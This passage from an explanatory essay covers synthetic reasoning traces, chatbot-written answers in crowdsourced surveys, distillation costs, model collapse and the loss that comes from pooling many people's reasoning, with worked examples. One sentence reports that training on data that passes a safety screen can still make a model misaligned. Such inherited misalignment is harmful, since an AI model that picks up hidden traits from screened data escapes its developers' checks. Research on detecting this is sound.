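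Newer estimates vary widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same survey on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. They flagged people who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted at least once per open-ended question, or who admitted using a model. These criteria flagged 8% of people on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, so the Prolific figure represents just four, but a larger study found a similar rate. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025, and about 9% gave answers consistent with using AI or other outside help.

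People's own reports suggest wider use. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* that 34% of participants from a popular research platform reported using language models to help with open-ended questions. Both figures can be right, since people who sometimes use a model may not use it in every survey. Keystroke checks can also miss people who retype a model's answer.

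Better-paid work has the same problem. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of the thousands of contractors who help improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

A small share of participants who pass off model answers as their own can supply a larger share of the text. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected model answers to one question had a median length of 31 words, compared with 12 for the rest. If 8% of participants gave 31-word model answers and everyone else wrote 12 words, models would have written about 18% of the text. Selecting for quality could raise that share. Flagged participants in the keystroke study outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so a dataset builder who keeps only the fullest and most accurate explanations may be selecting the model-written ones.

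Researchers have no reliable way to remove model-written answers from crowdsourced data. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of the 100 had noticed model-written answers, mostly because of their style or because people finished unusually fast. Of those 44, 57% excluded such answers, while 14% kept at least some without special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to answer the survey.

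Attempts to prevent AI use have had mixed results. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin asked one group of 50 not to use AI, and their checks flagged nobody, though the difference from four in 50 could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting. Nearly 30% of the participants then gave very poor answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question, and about 14% had no keystroke records, apparently because they had tampered with the survey's code.

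A few model-written solutions in a supposedly human dataset may do no harm when the goal is to train a model to solve problems, since student models often learn more from model-written text. They matter more to researchers studying how people reason, who could end up measuring a chatbot's reasoning instead.

### What a synthetic trace costs

*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several European universities, describes in unusual detail how much computing it took to generate a large synthetic dataset, SYNTH. The dataset contains 77.9 million examples, typically a question, a reasoning trace and an answer, with an average total length of about 1,000 tokens. Generating the final version took 6,144.6 chip-hours on NVIDIA H100s, or about 0.28 seconds of one chip's time per example. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the whole dataset would cost about $18,400 to generate. At that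 rate, roughly 190,000 examples would cost $45, the same as one hour of a professional's time.

This sum leaves out some expenses. The team first made 81,264 calls to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model, to get training examples for the smaller models that wrote SYNTH. It also used many chip-hours on earlier versions. And the facts in SYNTH come mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, which volunteers wrote without pay.

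Traces for hard problems cost more. R1's mathematical traces are about six times as long as a whole SYNTH example, and R1 is far larger than the 12-billion-parameter models that wrote most of SYNTH. Filtering adds to the cost as well. If one attempt costs *c* and a fraction *p* of attempts reach the right answer, the average cost of a trace that passes a final-answer filter is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

A problem the model solves once in 20 attempts therefore costs 20 times as much per kept trace as one it always solves. As *p* approaches zero, the cost grows without limit, and an expert's solution at $135 may become cheaper.

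### Access to traces

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120b and collect its full traces. Developers of closed models usually hide the traces or show only summaries, as OpenAI did with o1, its first reasoning model. Training on summaries usually works less well than training on full traces, as Bhambri and colleagues found with R1's traces.

Hiding the trace does not prevent distillation, because a rival can still collect answers and ask for explanations. Palazzolo's *OpenAI’s Latest Rivals Are Getting Help From… OpenAI* reported that OpenAI researchers believed some rivals were using o1, then the company's leading reasoning model, to generate training data. The report relied on one person who had spoken to those researchers, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's suspicions than of what the rivals did. Providers and governments acted against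 unauthorised distillation in 2026, and by November The Business Times was listing a "distillation crackdown" alongside US chip controls as a threat to Chinese AI development.

A closed model can still write reasoning traces on request. For SYNTH, researchers had Gemini write them in a compact notation they had designed. Such traces can be good training material, but they are not a record of Gemini's own reasoning.

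### How rare methods disappear

*The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, a loss of variety that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Rare kinds of text disappear first, and the loss can occur even if every example is correct.

The pencil problem has at least three sound solutions:

- Multiply, subtract and divide: 36 pencils, less 8, shared among 4.
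- Guess and check: 6 each would use 4 × 6 + 8 = 32 pencils, which is too few, so try 7.
- Share out the boxes first: each box gives everyone 3 pencils, so three boxes give 9 each. Everyone then hands back 2 to make up the teacher's 8, leaving 7.

Suppose 100 people solve the problem, and a model learns to use each method exactly as often as they did. It writes 100 traces, which become the only training data for the next model, and so on. The counts might go like this:

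| Training data | Multiply, subtract, divide | Guess and check | Share out the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's solutions | 90 | 9 | 1 |
| First model's traces | 92 | 8 | 0 |
| Second model's traces | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Third model's traces | 94 | 6 | 0 |

The counts are invented, but the pattern is likely. If a method has share *q* of the model's output, the chance that it is missing from *N* traces is

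$$(1-q)^N$$

With 100 traces per generation, a method that starts with a 1% share has a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation, 53% by the second and 62% by the third. Guess and check, which starts at 9%, has less than one chance in 10,000 of vanishing in the first generation. Its share can rise again after a fall, but once a method reaches zero, the next model has no examples of it to learn from.

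Larger samples preserve a method that appears in 1% of solutions, but much rarer methods can still disappear. Developers can also make rare methods disappear faster by sampling mainly the most likely text.

### Keeping the original data and checking what is added

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue for adding synthetic data to real data instead of replacing the real data. In the example, the second model would train on 200 traces, 100 from people and 100 from the first model. The trace from the person who shared out the boxes would still be in the data, so that method could become rarer but could not disappear from it.

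The web is closer to this case than to complete replacement. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) reports significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of 10,000 English-language pages sampled in July 2026. The share has been rising since late 2022, though the detection software will have misjudged some pages. Older human text remains available as synthetic text is added, provided someone keeps it and knows which text is human.

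Another remedy is to check synthetic data before training on it, as Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) propose in *Beyond Model Collapse*. This stops errors from building up, but it does not necessarily protect variety. Suppose a model gets the right answer 80% of the time with its usual method and 40% of the time with an unusual one. If it uses the unusual method in 10% of attempts, that method makes up 5.3% of the traces that pass a final-answer filter. If each new model trains on the previous model's filtered traces and the success rates stay the same, the share falls to 2.7% in the next generation and 1.4% in the one after. To preserve the unusual method, a developer has to select for variety as well as correctness.

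Training on unchecked data does not always cause immediate collapse. Alemohammad and colleagues point out that studies of collapse mainly concern long runs of self-training or data that replaces the original. They trained a small Qwen model briefly and gently on its own unfiltered text, and it improved in mathematics and code. The same amount of ordinary public text did not produce those gains. But some of the gains were temporary. With the most random of the three sets of self-written text, accuracy on GSM8K rose sharply and then fell back towards its starting level.

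### Reasoning habits that students inherit

Even one round of distillation can pass on a teacher's habits. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, collected traces from an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems. Every trace ended in the right answer. They fine-tuned four students on each set and averaged their accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

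| Student | Trained on R1's traces | Trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

Every student model did better when trained on the gpt-oss traces, although R1's traces were easier to fit. Training loss settled at about 0.2–0.3 on R1's traces and about 0.6 on gpt-oss's, so familiarity does not explain why the gpt-oss traces worked better. R1's traces contained more routine tokens, such as those in simple sums, which the students could predict with near certainty and learn little from.

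Li and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to label each reasoning step by its function. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps branched off to a new idea, compared with 22.5% in gpt-oss's. R1 followed such a step with another new idea 53% of the time, and gpt-oss did so 34% of the time, so R1 often left an idea before working out where it led. On AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-8B also moved directly from one new idea to another more often after training on R1's traces than after training on gpt-oss's.

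Two further experiments suggest that the extra branches were mostly wasted. The researchers deleted a random 10% of steps from every trace and trained the students again. The deletions hurt students trained on gpt-oss's traces much more than those trained on R1's, and on some benchmarks the shortened R1 traces produced slightly better students than the full ones.

They then ranked R1's traces by how many steps contained words such as "perhaps" or "alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half with the fewest such steps raised its average from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training on the other half lowered it to 56.2%. Removing the longest fifth of the traces instead lowered the average to 54.5%, so length doesn't explain the gain. Branching can't fully explain the gap between the teachers, though, because training on gpt-oss's traces gave an average of 62.7%.

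Teacher models have habits distinctive enough to identify them. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, had a language model compare pairs of traces, describe how they differed, and look for those features in new traces. One model trained mainly for code, for example, sometimes solved mathematics problems with Python functions. A simple classifier using these features correctly identified which of two models had written a trace 80–100% of the time when the models differed substantially in size, family or specialism.

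Models built on the same base were harder to tell apart. The smallest Qwen3 model was distilled from the largest, but the classifier could still distinguish them at least 80% of the time. The small models more often repeated their reasoning and rechecked the same information.

Inherited traits can also be harmful and hard to spot. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on data that passes a safety screen can still make it misaligned.

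### A model trained only on synthetic data

SYNTH is a severe test of synthetic data because its creators trained models on it alone, with no later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. When they prompted a large model with varied instructions, it kept producing a narrow range of questions. So they trained a separate model to write questions, and randomly varied the type, difficulty, intended reader and other features. They made 20% of the questions call for a correction, a refusal or a hedged answer, so that models trained on SYNTH would not learn that every question has a confident answer.

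The main comparison used three models with 600 million parameters and the same design. One was trained on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia, and one on a collection of educational PDFs. The last two were then briefly fine-tuned because they could not otherwise give valid multiple-choice answers.

| Training data | 22 multiple-choice tests | 8 open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
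| Educational PDFs | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The advantage is large, but the other two models scored close to chance on the multiple-choice tests, so they were weak baselines. The three runs also used similar amounts of compute only if one excludes the compute used to generate SYNTH. The SYNTH model took 843 chip-hours to train, compared with 941 and 1,015 for the others. Four models shared the dataset, and adding a quarter of the compute used to generate it brings the total to 2,379 chip-hours, more than twice that of either alternative.

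To find out what the traces contributed, the team trained another model on the same questions and answers without them. These are some of the results:

| Test | With traces | Without traces |
|---|---|---|
| NuclearQA (nuclear science) | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 42.6% | 33.5% |
| WikiFact (factual recall) | 14.3% | 10.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| ConflictQA (reasoning from supplied text) | 38.5% | 42.4% |
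| Average of 8 open-ended tests | 24.3% | 22.0% |
| Average of 22 multiple-choice tests | 42.2% | 41.8% |

The traces helped most with truthfulness and nuclear science, made almost no difference to the multiple-choice average, and hurt performance on ConflictQA. Each version of the model was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be noise. Even without traces, the SYNTH model was far ahead of the two trained on human text, so most of its advantage must come from other features of the data, such as the question-and-answer format.

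The traces may have helped make answers more truthful partly because they mark how certain each claim is. In the three larger SYNTH models, answers were less accurate when the trace contained mostly markers of doubt. For the largest, the share of claims supported by the source article fell from 50% to 41%. In the smallest model, with 56 million parameters, the markers did not predict accuracy.

These models also contain little information beyond their sources, and careful generation cannot make up for what the sources leave out. The largest model declined to answer 67% of questions about subjects from Wikipedia articles that were not in SYNTH, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. When the largest model did answer, its precision was 62%, compared with 82% on subjects that SYNTH covered.

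### Fewer ways of reasoning

Some researchers worry that models will narrow human reasoning as well as each other's. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, describe a loop in which models learn mostly from common ways of writing and thinking, people who use the models pick up those ways, and their writing becomes training data. The narrowing has to come from gaps in the data, from how developers sample and reward text, and from the number of people who use the same few models. The training objective does not by itself favor common patterns, since a model that fitted its data perfectly would use rare methods as often as they appear in the data.

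Step-by-step traces suit some kinds of reasoning better than others. Sourati and colleagues fear that the success of explicit, linear traces will discourage intuitive and associative thinking. As an example of reasoning that differs by culture, they note that Menominee children in North America often grouped animals by ecological relationships, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. If a dataset counted only the biological grouping as correct, a model trained on it would learn that the ecological one is wrong.

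The evidence for reduced variety is stronger for writing and ideas than for reasoning. In one study that the review cites, people using ChatGPT produced more ideas in more detail, but different users' ideas were more alike. Xu and Malkin's survey showed the same pattern. Suspected model answers mentioned a median of four themes, compared with one in the other answers, but were more similar to each other in meaning (a score of 0.535, compared with 0.347). A reader judging the answers one at a time would probably find the model-written ones richer, and would notice their similarity only by comparing many of them.

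Few studies have tested whether people who use models come to solve problems in fewer ways. In models, the narrowing sometimes results from developers' design choices. About 20% of SYNTH is in languages other than English, but its reasoning traces are in English even when the question is not. Its developers also acknowledge that their choice of topics reflects the interests of English-speaking Wikipedia contributors.

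## What is lost when many people's reasoning is pooled

Pooled data combine the traces or judgements of many people without recording who produced which. Researchers can learn a lot from them, but a description that fits the group may fit none of its members. There are three levels to keep apart:

- **The average or majority response:** the mean rating, or the answer most people give.
- **The distribution of responses:** how often each answer occurs.
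- **The individual pattern:** how one person's answers go together across steps and problems.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe judge three steps in an argument about a train journey, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

| | The train leaves at noon or later | The journey takes at least two hours | The train arrives before two o'clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 1 |
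| Majority | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any two of these claims can be true together, so each of the three people is consistent. But a train that leaves at noon and takes two hours can't arrive before two, so taking the majority view at each step produces a contradiction that nobody in the group accepted.

A model that always accepts all three claims matches the majority on every claim but gets the distribution wrong, because a third of the group rejects each one. A model that accepts each claim with probability 2/3, independently of the others, gets the distribution right for every claim. But it accepts all three 30% of the time (8/27), and it produces one of the three real patterns only 44% of the time (12/27).

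Combining several people's step labels by majority vote can create a pattern like this. Fine-tuning on whole traces is safer, because the model predicts each step from the ones before it and can learn that people who accept the first two claims reject the third. However, the model cannot learn which of the pooled traces came from the same person.

### The cost of not knowing the person

Imagine that half of all people always solve sharing problems like Maya's by multiplying, subtracting and dividing, while the other half always guess and check. To keep the sums simple, imagine also that each method leads to exactly one possible text. A model that doesn't know who is solving the problem can do no better than give each text a probability of 1/2. Whichever text appears, the loss is −log₂(1/2) = 1 bit. (This is the fine-tuning loss with logarithms to base 2.)

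Over 20 problems, the loss adds up to 20 bits. If the model knows which group the person belongs to, the loss is zero. One earlier trace by the same person would also be enough to identify the group, so if the model sees the person's earlier traces, the total loss over the 20 problems is 1 bit.

Without that knowledge, the model is also unlikely to behave like any one person. Each person in the example uses a single method for all ten problems, but if the model picks a method afresh for each problem, it has only a 1 in 512 chance of doing the same.

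The general result is similar. Write *x* for the problem, *t* for the trace and *u* for the person who wrote it. Training on pooled traces pushes the model towards the mixture of everyone who contributed:

$$p(t \mid x) = \sum_u p(u \mid x)\, p(t \mid x, u)$$

Here *p*(*u* | *x*) is person *u*'s share of the traces, so someone who wrote ten solutions counts ten times as much as someone who wrote one. A model's average loss has two parts. One is the entropy of the pooled traces, *H*(*T* | *X*), which measures how unpredictable they are once the problem is known. The other is the KL divergence between the mixture and the model's own probabilities, which reaches zero when the two match. A model that also knew the person could get its loss down to *H*(*T* | *X*, *U*). The difference is the mutual information between person and trace, given the problem:

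$$I(T; U \mid X) = H(T \mid X) - H(T \mid X, U)$$

Neither a larger model nor more pooled data can remove this loss. Its size depends on how consistent people are:

| How people choose between the two methods | Loss without knowing the person | Loss knowing the person | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person always uses the same one | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Each person uses a favourite 80% of the time | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
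| Everyone picks at random each time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

If half the people prefer one method and half prefer the other, half of the pooled traces use each method in all three cases. Researchers therefore can't tell from the pooled data how much information was lost by pooling. To find out, they need several responses linked to each person.

Pooling many people's reasoning makes a model worse at predicting people, but a model that has learned the mixture perfectly may still solve every problem by either method.

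### Learning curves that nobody follows

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* explains that they usually average over participants in the hope that individual differences will mostly cancel out. Averaging may well cancel random slips, but it often doesn't cancel differences in how people learn.

The textbook chapter *Combining Information from Multiple Participants* uses 100 simulated learners to show how an average can hide the way individuals learn. Each learner guesses for a while, has a sudden insight, and then improves at a nearly constant rate. The insight comes almost at once for some learners and only after 80 trials for others. The average curve rises smoothly from the first trial, so it looks like gradual learning, which none of the learners shows. The simulation imitates a 1953 experiment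 in which rats learned to distinguish levels of brightness.

In 1956, the psychologist William Estes worked out which curves keep their shape when researchers average them. A curve keeps its shape if each of its parameters either stands alone or multiplies something that depends only on the amount of practice, *x*. So *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*² keeps its shape, but *y* = *a* + *be*^(−*cx*) does not, because *c* is inside the exponent.

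Averaging two people's error rates can produce a learning curve that fits neither of them. Suppose one person's error rate falls by 10% with each round of practice and another's falls by 63%. If they start with the same error rate, their average falls by 36% in the first round but by only about 10% in the tenth, because by then the faster learner makes almost no errors. The average makes learning appear to slow down, although each person's error rate keeps falling by the same percentage every round.

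Averaging has misled researchers about real data. Averaging exponential curves like these tends to produce a power function instead, according to *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023). Psychologists long believed in a "power law of practice". When Heathcote and colleagues looked at individual learners in 2000, they found exponential curves fitted better, and they attributed the power law's popularity to the use of averaged data.

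Pooling can even reverse a comparison. In 1973, the University of California at Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. Yet women had the higher admission rate in each of the four departments that the textbook chapter lists. The pooled rate for women was lower because they were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Similarly, if people check their work mainly on hard problems, pooled reasoning traces could show more errors in checked solutions than in unchecked ones, even if checking helps on every problem.

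### Averaging over methods

Newell (1973), in *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, argued that psychologists cannot predict what a person will do without knowing which method that person is using. His two rules for experimenters were to know the method and to "never average over methods". He warned that averaging produces "garbage or, even worse, spurious regularity".

One of his examples concerns how quickly people can tell how many dots they are looking at. For small numbers of dots, each extra dot seemed to add 66 milliseconds. The figure fell to 25 milliseconds when the experimenter used only one person's responses made without moving the eyes, because the larger figure had combined responses made with and without eye movements.

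Children's addition provides a clear example of spurious regularity. Psychologists had long believed that six- and seven-year-olds add by counting up from the larger number, so that a child working out 3 + 6 thinks "6, 7, 8, 9". If so, the time a child needs should rise linearly with the smaller number, and many studies found that it did.

*Transitions in Strategy Choices* describes a 1987 experiment in which Siegler timed children and also asked them how they had solved each problem. The averaged times again rose in a straight line. But the children reported five strategies, and most used at least three. They reported counting up from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

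The children's times support what they said. On trials where they reported counting up, the smaller number accounted for 86% of the variation in their times. On the other trials, it always accounted for less than 40%.

A simplified case shows how the average could mislead so many researchers. Suppose that counting takes one second per count, and that on every problem children count on 36% of trials and otherwise recall the answer in a fixed time. The average time then rises in a straight line, by 0.36 seconds per count. Estes's rule doesn't help, because a straight line keeps its shape under averaging. Counting would also produce a straight line, but no child counts that fast, and on 64% of trials the children don't count.

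Siegler's results also show that a child doesn't have one fixed method, and that the choice depends on the problem. Young children count up from the larger number much more often for 9 + 1, where it saves nearly all the work, than for 5 + 5, where they more often count from one. Predicting how a particular child will solve a problem requires knowing which strategies the child has and when the child uses each one. The child's answers alone would reveal little of this, since all five strategies can lead to the right sum.

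Reports like these are useful but imperfect. In a later experiment, some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number.

### How far a model can get without knowing the person

Research on syllogisms has quantified this limit. A syllogism has two premises, such as "All A are B" and "All B are C", and the task is to say what follows about A and C. There are 64 types of problem and nine possible responses, including that nothing follows. People often make logical errors, and psychologists have proposed at least twelve theories of how they reach their answers.

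Riesterer, Brand and Ragni (2019), in *Predictive Modeling of Individual Human Cognition*, tested such theories on 139 people who had each solved all 64 problems. The task was to predict each person's answers, using the other 138 people as training data. For comparison, they included a predictor that always gives the most frequent answer to each problem.

No predictor that ignores individual differences can beat the most frequent answer, apart from luck in the sample. Such a predictor has to give everyone the same answer to a given problem, so it does best by choosing the most popular one. With *r* for a response, the highest accuracy it can reach is

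$$\frac{1}{64}\sum_{x} \max_r\, p(r \mid x)$$

If 50% of people choose one answer to a problem, 30% another and 20% a third, a model that always predicts the first is right 50% of the time. A model that gives the three answers in those proportions is right only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). A model therefore scores higher on accuracy if it always gives the majority answer, even though varying its answers in those proportions would represent the group better.

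| Predictor | Adapts to the person? | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 11% |
| Seven psychological theories | No | 18–34% |
| Most frequent answer | No | 44% |
| Two neural networks | Yes | 48% |

*Boosting Cognitive Modelling for Human Reasoning*, by Bhadra and Ragni, reports that the theories reach about 80% accuracy on pooled data but less than 40% on individuals. The two figures measure different things. An earlier comparison tested whether theories predicted the responses that at least 16% of people give to each problem, so a theory also scored for the many responses it correctly left out. Even so, a theory that scores ten points below the most frequent answer neglects individuals and doesn't describe the group very well either.

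The networks' small gain over the most frequent answer could mean that people are too inconsistent to predict, or that these networks, trained on only 138 people, made poor use of the information they had about each person. Riesterer and colleagues suggested that an accuracy of about 50% might be close to the limit. One of the networks took a problem as input and produced a response. Its training data contained different answers from different people to the same problem, which the researchers note pushes the network towards imitating an average reasoner. It moved away from the average only through further training on the person's own answers as they came in.

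Later work suggests that people are more predictable than that. Bhadra and Ragni had ChatGPT write a short program that learns rules from one person's first 40 answers and predicts the remaining 24. The program records, for example, which kind of conclusion the person usually draws from two "some ... not" premises. One participant usually answered with a "some" conclusion, where a well-known theory predicts "some ... not". The program correctly predicted 83% of this person's answers, and the theory predicted 71%.

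On average the program was right 68% of the time on the same set of syllogisms. On problems about directions, such as where a bridge is if the mall is south of the park and the park is west of the bridge, a similar program reached 81%, compared with 67% for the most frequent answer. These figures may be too high, because both programs can predict more than one answer to a problem. If a match with any of them counted as correct, the scores aren't comparable with those of a predictor that gets one guess. The result for directions still suggests that individual patterns carry useful information, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

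### When people disagree for good reasons

Many everyday inferences, unlike syllogisms, have no logically correct answer. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProbCOPA, a dataset of 210 such inferences, each pairing a situation with a possible effect. In one item, a drought occurs and the possible effect is that the crops perish. In another, the same drought is paired with the water becoming contaminated. Between 25 and 30 different people rated how likely each effect was on a scale from 0 to 100.

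The pooled ratings were very stable. When 30 new people rated a sample of 30 items, their mean ratings correlated at 0.98 with the original ones. But individuals differed a good deal, especially on items whose median rating was near the middle of the scale. People never closely agreed that an item was moderately likely, so a group rating near 50 is weak evidence that any particular person is unsure. People also tended to take longer on the items they disagreed about (a correlation of 0.31), which suggests that the disagreement wasn't just carelessness.

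Kamath and colleagues then gave each item 30 times to each of eight reasoning models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models matched people fairly well on items that people found very likely or very unlikely. They did much worse on the rest because they rarely gave ratings in the middle of the scale.

The models' ratings also varied much less than people's. Gemini 3's varied less on every one of the 210 items, and the other models' almost never varied more. Three attempts to fix this had little success:

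- **More randomness:** turning up the sampling temperature made some models' ratings more varied, but many responses dissolved into random tokens before reaching human levels of variety.
- **Personas:** telling the model to be, say, a 58-year-old factory worker in Detroit had only a limited effect.
- **Combining models:** pooling the ratings of all the models came closer to the human distribution, but not as close as a second group of people did.

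Longer reasoning made no significant difference to the median ratings. In 90 of 100 traces that the researchers read, the model did consider alternatives, such as taking a bike with a flat tyre to a shop instead of pumping it up. Gemini 3 also wrote longer traces for items that people disagreed about (a correlation of 0.50), though for GLM-4.6 the correlation was only 0.14. So some models' traces reflect human disagreement more than their ratings do.

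Thirty responses from one model are more like thirty ratings from one person than ratings from thirty people. No one in the study was asked to rate the same item repeatedly, so the results don't show whether a model varies less than an individual does. But comparing a model with a group is appropriate for anyone who wants to use the model in place of the group, and these models, all from 2025, were clearly inadequate for that purpose.

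Disagreement also matters when researchers turn judgements into labels, as in natural language inference, where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Kamath and colleagues cite several studies of standard datasets in which people's disagreements went beyond noise and mistakes, and their judgements often formed two separate clusters. They criticise a 2020 dataset by Tongfei Chen and colleagues for using the mean of only two or three ratings as the correct answer. If one person thinks an inference almost certain and another thinks it almost impossible, the mean rates it as moderately likely, which neither of them believes.

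People's explanations can show where such a split comes from. Research, including work by Nan-Jiang Jiang, Chenhao Tan and Marie-Catherine de Marneffe (2023) on explanations for these labels, points to different interpretations of the same sentences. Kamath and colleagues introduce their study with an example in which there is an accident on the highway and the possible effect is that traffic is largely unaffected. One person may picture a blocked lane and another a car in a ditch. Their ratings would differ, but each would make sense given what the person imagined.

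Agreement on a label can also hide different reasons for it. Two people might both call the effect unlikely, one because accidents block lanes and the other because drivers slow down to look. Keeping a single rationale for the label would drop one of these reasons and leave no sign of it in the training data. Merging the two would keep both reasons but produce a trace that neither person wrote.

On ProbCOPA, however, no item's ratings clearly formed more than one cluster in statistical tests. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the choice of items may explain the difference from older datasets.

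### Why a language model is not the average person

Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, uses the term "average human fallacy" for treating a language model's answers as those of a typical human because the model learned from many people's writing. Models train on a biased sample of text, and developers then fine-tune them to be accurate and helpful, aiming to surpass average human performance.

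The mixture formula gives another reason for doubt. Even a model that had learned its training text perfectly would represent people in proportion to how much they had written, and would leave out those who had written nothing. Even if a model did match the average person, it might not resemble any real person, like the majority in the train example. A researcher using a model in place of human participants therefore has to check it against real people at the level that matters for the study. A match on average opinions gives some support for using the model to estimate averages, but very little for using it to simulate an individual.

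A model can match an individual's reasoning more closely if its input contains clues about that person, such as their earlier answers. The benchmark HugAgent tests how well current models use such clues.

### When pooling is the right choice

For a problem with one right answer, pooling may be what a developer wants. If several people independently check a step and each is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 90% of the time, among five 94% and among nine 98%. Their individual habits are noise for this purpose, and voting removes much of it.

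A pattern that nobody produced can then be an improvement. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe checked the same three sound steps of a proof, and each wrongly rejected a different one. The majority labels, (1, 1, 1), would be the only fully correct set. The numbers are the same as in the train example, but here all three steps can be true together, and the aim is to find out whether they are, not to describe Ana, Ben or Chloe.

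Voting helps only if people are right more often than not. On a hard step that each person judges correctly 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%. Voting also doesn't correct shared mistakes, so nine people who learned the same wrong rule are no better than one. Experts often disagree about where an olympiad solution goes wrong, so majority labels are least trustworthy on the problems where developers most need them.

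Pooling can also be useful in research on how people reason. One person's few responses may be too noisy to support any conclusion, and a model with many adjustable parameters can fit that noise. In *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, Estes and Maddox (2005) compare the risks of relying on individual data with those of relying on averages. To pool carefully, researchers can test statistically for differences between people before averaging. With response times, they can average everyone's fastest tenth, everyone's median and so on, which usually preserves the shape of the individual distributions better than combining all the times.

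Linked data cost more to collect because each person has to answer many problems. The syllogism dataset, for example, contains 8,896 responses from only 139 people. But once a project has several responses from each person, storing an anonymous identifier with each response adds almost nothing to the expense. Researchers can still pool the data when that suits their purpose, but if they discard the identifiers, they usually can't work out later which responses came from the same person.

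## Testing whether a model can follow one person's reasoning

To test whether a model can follow one person's reasoning, researchers have to ask that person many questions, show the model some of the answers and have it predict the rest.

### What the test needs

To test whether a model can predict how Ben solves sharing problems like Maya's, researchers need several of his solutions. They have to withhold some for the test, because otherwise the model could repeat solutions it has already seen.

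These tests also need a population baseline, such as always predicting the most common method. If 70% of people solve a problem by multiplying, subtracting and dividing, this baseline is 70% accurate.

Finally, researchers need to know how consistent people are, because no model can reliably predict someone who picks a method at random. They usually measure this by asking people the same questions again a week or two later. The rate at which the two sets of answers agree is called the test–retest ceiling.

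The baseline and the ceiling together put a model's score in context:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{model} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the baseline is 70% and the ceiling is 90%, a model with 75% accuracy has closed only a quarter of the gap.

The ceiling is a rough benchmark that a model can exceed. Someone who gives the same yes-or-no answer 92% of the time will agree with herself on 85% of retests (0.92² + 0.08²), but a model that always predicts her usual answer will be right 92% of the time. The ceiling can also be too high if people remember their first answers.

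### HugAgent's two tasks

*HugAgent*, by Li, Mo and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), is a benchmark with all of these parts. Li and colleagues recruited more than 120 people online and kept 54. They dropped people whose answers were repetitive or too short, who mostly disputed the task, or whose interviews produced fewer than five distinct ideas. The results therefore describe people who explain their thinking in some detail.

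The topics were universal healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (allowing taller apartment buildings in residential neighbourhoods). In a survey, people rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. They then gave new ratings for hypothetical scenarios. A chatbot also interviewed them, basing its follow-up questions on the causes and effects they had mentioned. People could speak or type their answers and edit them before submitting, so the transcripts are closer to considered explanations than to thinking aloud.

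One participant said of surveillance cameras, "If the system can't be trusted, people will oppose it", and described safety as the priority. The benchmark's two tasks use such remarks differently.

In belief-state inference, the model has to work out what the person already thinks. Here it must decide whether this person believes that more accurate and reliable technology would have a positive or a negative effect on support for cameras. The remark about trust points to "positive". There are 356 questions of this kind, and the correct answers come from parts of the interview that the model does not see.

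In the belief-update task, the model has to predict how the person will respond to a change. Suppose the authorities kept footage for only two days and looked at it only after a problem. These were the participant's ratings:

| Item | Scale | Participant's rating | Predictions that count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion after the change | 1–10 | 8 | 6 to 10 |
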